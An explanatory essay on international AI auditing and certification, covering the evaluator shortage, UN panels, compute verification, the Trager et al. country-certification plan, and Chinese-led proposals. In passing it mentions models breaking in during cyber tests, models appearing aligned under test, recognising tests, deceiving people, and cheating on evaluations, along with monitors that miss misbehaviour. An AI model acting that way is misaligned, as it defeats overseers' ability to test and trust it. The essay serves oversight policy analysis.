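There may not be enough people who can audit AI. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Many of these governments would be hiring from the same small pool of people as the developers.

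Anthropic's search of its cyber tests gives an idea of the workload. It found six runs with break-ins among 141,006. Suppose six evaluators each read 100 randomly chosen transcripts a day for 20 working days. They would get through 12,000, or about 8.5% of the total, and their chance of seeing at least one of the six would be

$$1-(1-0.085)^6 \approx 0.41$$

After a month of reading, the team would more likely than not have found nothing. A monitor that flagged 1% of the runs, including five of the six bad ones, would cut the reading to about 1,400 transcripts, which they could finish in less than three days. But they would then depend on the monitor and would have to test it for the kinds of misbehaviour it misses.

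AI can also do some of the reading, but this carries its own risks. The three outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach delegated much of their analysis to AI agents because there was so much material. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, Mother Jones reports. Skilled people are also needed to check the agents, so automation reduces the shortage without ending it. It is not yet known whether there are enough such people to meet Illinois's 2028 deadline.

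## United Nations proposals and plans for an international certifier

Illinois can require AI developers to hire auditors, and the European Union can fine developers, but most governments have no comparable power over the companies whose models their citizens use. They also lack people who can test a frontier model. Since 2024, United Nations bodies have responded with advice, a scientific panel and a forum for governments. Some researchers want an international organisation that could refuse to certify a country, which would put that country at a real disadvantage.

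### What the UN bodies recommend

The UN formed its High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with members serving in a personal capacity, to recommend ways of governing AI internationally. Its *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) makes seven recommendations, and the one closest to validation is an "AI standards exchange". Standards bodies, companies, scientists and civil society groups would keep a shared register of definitions and standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems, debate them, and look for gaps.

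The main standards bodies had three AI standards between them in 2018 and 117 by June 2024, but no agreed definitions of basic terms such as safety, fairness and transparency. With a register, a health ministry could at least look up which standard a supplier meant when it called its chatbot safe. But the AI institutes' joint tests showed that scores on the same test also depend on the prompts, so the register would have to specify settings as well as tests.

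None of the seven recommendations would let an international body delay a release. The Advisory Body raised the idea of an international AI agency only as a question, outside its recommendations. It was more concerned about who takes part in decisions. Seven countries had joined all of seven major AI initiatives outside the UN, and 118 had joined none of them.

In 2025 the General Assembly acted on two of the recommendations by adopting resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel has 40 members from every region, including the United States and China. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair it. Its mandate is to assess the evidence on non-military AI without prescribing policy.

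The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. It concluded that without rigorous independent assessment similar to that for medicines and aircraft, assurance for AI "largely depends on developer goodwill".

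The Panel wants evaluators to examine the deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. It also gives a good reason for more countries to take part. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data, and safeguards may not fit local habits. For example, an English test about American bank transfers would not show whether a model helps a fraudster in East Africa target mobile money accounts in a local language.

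The Panel can't yet tell governments which checks work. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that they rarely measure real-world effects. The United Nations (2026) expects the Panel's first full report in 2027.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. The United Nations (2026) describes it as a platform where governments and others discuss cooperation and share good practice. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations, so most of the 118 that had joined none of the earlier initiatives must have been there. CADE's list of recurring themes includes unequal access to AI, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation, but not testing before release.

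The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, makes the most far-reaching proposal. Its report, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), calls for governance that mandates rigorous evaluations, including safety cases, because a model may appear aligned under test conditions when it isn't. Only governments can impose such a mandate, and the ITU can't compel them to. The ITU also offered the Dialogue "Ten Pillars for AI Governance", a summary of the ITU's own 2025 governance meeting, as a possible starting point.

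None of these documents binds any state, but they may influence national laws, since a small country writing its first AI law can borrow from them without hiring its own experts.

### What compute verification can reveal

The ITU argues that verification could turn voluntary principles into "credible, coordinated action", as it has in arms control. Its argument relies on *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The board's independent scientists advise the Secretary-General, and their brief is not a UN position.

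The Board considers computing power one of the most promising things to verify. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide or copy than data and software. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Rival governments may refuse to show each other their models but agree to let inspectors count chips.

The amount of computing in a training run is

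$$C = N \, r \, t$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $r$ is the number of useful operations each performs per second, and $t$ is the time in seconds. If 10,000 chips each perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, they reach the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ in about 29 days. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run uses nearly 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

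An inspector can do the same calculation in reverse, starting from the reading on a sealed power meter. If the developer declared a run of only $10^{24}$ operations on those chips, 90% of the electricity would be unexplained. The developer could reply that the chips spent the rest of the month answering customers, so the Board suggests also monitoring the traffic between chips. Chips training one large model together exchange data constantly, whereas chips running separate copies of a finished model exchange less.

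Inspectors could compare the meter readings with a register of large training runs. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and a cloud company would check for that notification before supplying the chips. Heavy training traffic in a data centre with no registered run would be a reason to investigate. The Board acknowledges that developers could rent chips in a country outside the scheme, and that smugglers could divert chips before anyone installed a meter.

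Engineers could fit tamper-detecting meters to existing data centres. Chips that could prove what they had computed would take longer, and experts disagree about whether they would work between rival states. Estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to a judgment that it can't be done. A treaty that depended on such chips would therefore be premature.

Compute verification can't show that a model is safe, because a safe model and a dangerous one can take the same number of chips and the same electricity and time to train. If one developer removes instructions for growing pathogens from its training data and another leaves them in, their meters will give the same readings. The Board points out that meters and traffic monitors can't show what a computation contains.

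They would also miss most misuse, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or about $7.4 \times 10^{10}$ operations. Generating a million tokens takes about $7.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations, roughly one 45-millionth of the computing used to train it. Someone could plan a crime with the finished model without visibly changing a data centre's electricity use.

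Confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips, comes closer to validation. The developer supplies a private model and the evaluator supplies private questions. Both parties inspect the program that will run the test, and only the final result leaves the chip. If the chip also recorded a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a foreign regulator could check that the tested model was the one on sale. The United States and China could then trust each other's test scores without handing over their models.

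That would be valuable, but a genuine score can still come from a poor test, and a model that recognises tests could recognise this one. The Board also doubts that confidential computing would withstand every state's spies. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board published a separate brief on AI deception, which counting chips would not detect. A deceptive system misleads people about what it knows, intends or can do.

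### Certifying countries instead of models

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. The twelve authors include academics and two Microsoft employees. They leave military AI aside because they expect agreement on it to be slower. Their plan has five main steps:

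1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up regulators and agree with other countries on minimum standards.
2. A group of countries founds the organisation, which develops those standards with national regulators.
3. The organisation audits each country, checking whether it has adopted the standards in law and can reliably enforce them.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them advanced chips.
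5. In a stricter version, a country must adopt these trade bans to obtain its own certificate.

The fifth step is meant to solve a common problem with international agreements. A country that punishes an offender loses trade and goodwill, so each country prefers to leave the punishing to others. Under the stricter version, a country that failed to impose the bans could lose its own certificate.

Trager and colleagues sketch one possible standard with three kinds of national licence. One would cover each model trained with more than $10^{24}$ operations, another would cover the companies that train such models, and the third would cover data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres could not serve unlicensed developers. Before training, a developer would tell its regulator about the data, methods and hardware. The developer or a third party would then evaluate the risks,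 and the regulator would control how the developer released the model.

The power to withhold approval from a model would therefore stay with its home country. If a national regulator ignored a failed test and licensed a model that helped novices make a weapon, the international organisation couldn't recall the model. It could only withdraw the country's certificate, which would shut all of that country's AI companies, including the careful ones, out of the certified markets. Such a severe penalty might be hard to use, but the threat of it would give careful companies a strong reason to complain about a lax regulator at home.

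The suggested thresholds show how quickly such rules can go out of date. At the chip speed used above, 1,000 chips would finish a run of $10^{24}$ operations in 29 days. If a model needed a licence, its developer could still train it in a data centre too small to need one, and only the developer would have to report the run. Trager and colleagues expected to adjust the threshold for models over time. Their original threshold is stricter than the EU's and would cover DeepSeek-V3 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which both fall below the EU threshold.

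Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, while keeping the power to impose penalties. This would cost less than building a national testing agency. It might also produce more consistent results than dozens of new agencies with a few staff each.

### Aviation, finance, nuclear power and medicines

Trager and colleagues model their proposal mainly on the international rules for shipping, civil aviation and money laundering. Other proposals draw on nuclear inspections or the approval of medicines.

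| Precedent | Who checks whom | What happens after a failure | Why AI is harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | A UN agency audits countries | Other countries can bar flights | Software doesn't have to land at an airport |
| Money laundering | An intergovernmental task force assesses countries | The task force can list the country publicly | Regulators may never learn about many harms |
| Nuclear energy | A UN-linked agency inspects countries' nuclear activities | The agency can refer the country to the UN Security Council | People can copy model weights but not uranium |
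| Medicines | National regulators review companies' evidence | The company can't sell the drug | Attackers look for a model's weaknesses |

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards and audits how well countries oversee their airlines, but it can't ground a plane. National governments enforce the standards. The American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if its government falls short of the standards, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet them. ICAO also helps countries improve. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

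As evidence that the system works, Trager and colleagues cite a fall in aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while the number of passengers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly over that period, so the figures don't show how much of the large gain in safety is due to the audits.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses countries' defences against money laundering and terrorist financing. The share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is much stronger evidence that international pressure can change national rules than that money laundering has fallen, which Trager and colleagues accept is hard to measure. A country could pass every recommended law and still catch few criminals, so the FATF also assesses 11 practical outcomes. An AI certifier would need to do something similar.

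OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world might need an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Trager and colleagues doubt that this would work. The IAEA refers violations to the Security Council, where decisions are slow and highly political. The United States and China both have vetoes there, so either could block its own punishment. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency's inspections check only the claims of countries without nuclear weapons, so a close copy for AI would exempt the countries with the most capable models.

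In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton called for an AI authority like a drug regulator. In most countries, a company that wants to sell a new medicine must first show that its benefits outweigh its risks, and it can't start selling just because the regulator is slow to reply. The same rule for AI would be far stricter than the EU's AI Act or the bill introduced in Congress in November, since both can allow a release without official approval.

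The best reason to copy drug regulation is that it makes the company prove its product is safe. The company knows the most about its product, and when it has the burden of proof, it can't benefit from a lack of evidence. A regulator that had to prove danger would be at a disadvantage because the developer controls the model, the logs and the staff.

Drug trials, however, suit harms that occur more or less at random. The rule of three works well in these trials because future patients will probably resemble those in the trial, and nobody is trying to make the drug fail, as attackers do with a language model. Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. Regulators could approve a model only for specific uses, such as medical advice, but this would not stop someone who stole the weights from using it for other purposes.

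The drug model is compatible with the plan for certifying countries, because drug approval is mostly a national or regional job and no global regulator decides which medicines may be sold. A country could give its own AI authority the power to refuse a release, and the international organisation could check whether that authority was competent and willing to use that power.

### Incentives to join

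Trager and colleagues rely on trade to attract members. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from exports that involve AI, and complying with the standards would cost it $3 billion. If a share $s$ of its export market lies in certified countries, staying out would cost it $10s$ billion. It gains from joining when

$$10s > 3$$

or once certified countries make up more than 30% of its export market. With only a few small members, trade alone would persuade hardly anybody. Beyond some point, each new member would make it more expensive for the rest to stay out.

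If a large market left, the remaining members would benefit less from membership, and Trager and colleagues warn that the stricter version could then unravel. They cite research finding that treaties with trade provisions are much more likely to achieve their aims. This is encouraging, but governments may accept trade penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey.

The trade threat would also be weakest against the countries whose participation matters most. According to the United Nations panel, 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States in 2025, and 15% was in China. Both countries have huge home markets. An alliance without the United States would have to threaten its members' main supplier of AI, and many members would suffer more from a ban than American developers would.

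Detecting violations would be difficult too. Officials can turn away an aircraft, but they can't tell by looking at a car whether its designer used a model from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The import ban would probably work best for paid access to models and for large companies whose records an auditor can inspect. A small company could use a forbidden model briefly without leaving any evidence that customs officers could find.

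By joining, developing countries would gain access to shared testers and a voice in the standards, but a country that couldn't meet the standards in time might lose access to chips it needed for hospitals or universities. Offering help and a long transition before any penalties would make sense.

### State secrets and downloadable models

Inspectors could steal frontier developers' methods or have them stolen by hackers. Historians believe some countries used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Trager and colleagues propose reducing this risk by having each country's own regulator inspect its companies. The international organisation would review how each regulator works but would not normally see the models.

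Some secrets could leak through the standards. Suppose an American developer found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power. To keep covering equally capable models, the organisation would have to lower its threshold from $10^{24}$ to $10^{23}$ operations. If the United States proposed this, every rival could infer that such a method existed. Regulators can use a model's computing budget and test scores to estimate the improvement without learning the method, but even the estimate is useful to a competitor.

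The IAEA faced a similar problem with evidence from spies. It limited such evidence to a few staff and made them sign confidentiality agreements, but still judged the claims for itself. An AI organisation could do the same, or accept a recommended standard without a full explanation. Other governments would then have to trust the country that proposed it. They would also have to trust home regulators not to protect national champions, which would be hard while CAISI's test results remain unpublished.

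Open-weight models are a harder problem because nobody can recall them. The United Nations panel rates developers' ability to prevent misuse of these models as "almost none", since anyone can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. Any approval would have to come before publication. The trade ban would do little afterwards, because a developer in an uncertified country could put its model online for free.

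Refusing all powerful open models would also do harm, much of it to countries that can't build frontier models. Developers there adapt open-weight models for work such as predicting crop yields and reading medical images. They can keep sensitive data in their own countries, and no foreign company can cut off their access. A certifier could reasonably demand stronger evidence before allowing dangerous capabilities to be published, because publication can't be reversed, but it would need a different rule for a model that mainly helped farmers.

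### Chinese proposals and American rivalry

Nuclear powers share an interest in preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and nearly every country wants planes to land safely. Trager and colleagues see less common ground on AI, where the United States and China might each use inspections to learn about the other's best companies. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* includes the Geneva Dialogue among the meetings of 2026, and as its title suggests, the two countries have not been moving closer.

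In July 2025 China's government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published a more detailed Chinese-led proposal on risk, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as European and other foreign experts. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who was also one of Trager's co-authors. The proposal doesn't represent the position of any state.

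The paper recommends stricter checks where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Developers should set capability thresholds in advance, then evaluate dangerous capabilities and carry out red teaming before deployment. People should also be able to take over from a system, reduce its functions, return to an earlier version or shut it down. American and European safety teams would agree with most of these recommendations.

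The World Internet Conference recommends internationally coordinated evaluations with comparable results, and coordinated verification of whether developers keep their safety commitments. It also calls for joint responses to incidents, better arrangements for agents and open models, and help for countries with less expertise. Each participant's responsibilities should match what it can control. For instance, a company that hosts a model can block a user, but an open-weight developer usually can't.

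The study assessed how prepared governments are in 24 countries, using 22 indicators in six areas and public information up to 31 August 2026. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven of the 24, had fairly stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for reporting incidents and near misses. The study warns against using the results to rank countries, and public documents can't show whether an agency does its job well. Even so, the figure suggests that many countries would fail a serious certification audit today.

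The Chinese-led plan would be much easier to agree on than Trager's, because its summary of joint action contains no trade ban and no international body that certifies countries. Its main weakness is that if a government joined the coordinated tests and then ignored an alarming result, the other participants could publish their disagreement but would have no agreed penalty. American and Chinese testers could still start comparing methods without first settling what authority each side has over the other.

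### Approval without agreed tests

Any body that can refuse approval needs tests that different regulators can repeat. Suppose countries agree to reject any model that takes over a simulated network in more than half of its attempts. Two regulators test the same model, whose true success rate is 40%, and each makes ten attempts. Each regulator has about a 17% chance of seeing six or more successes and wrongly rejecting the model, so the chance that they reach opposite decisions is

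$$2 \times 0.17 \times 0.83 \approx 0.28$$

If each regulator makes 100 attempts, the chance of opposite decisions falls to about 3%. But more attempts would correct only for luck, not for one regulator using a better prompt, giving the model a larger budget or failing to notice the model cheating. The AI institutes explained some of their differences by sharing code and admitting mistakes, which they might have found harder if a certificate worth billions of dollars in trade had depended on the result.

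The proposal by Trager and colleagues avoids part of this problem because the international body would certify national systems and wait for enough agreement on minimum standards. An auditor can check whether a regulator has trained staff, legal powers and a record of enforcement before experts agree on every test. But a regulator could have all of these and still use tests that every model passes.

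A certifier could test whether national regulators can detect dangerous behaviour by sending them all the same models, much as laboratories check one another by testing the same sample. Each regulator would receive one model with a hidden dangerous behaviour and one ordinary model, without being told which was which. If only half of them found the problem, governments would learn that they weren't ready to rely on one another's approvals. The exercise could use a small model built for the purpose, so neither the United States nor China would have to reveal a real one.
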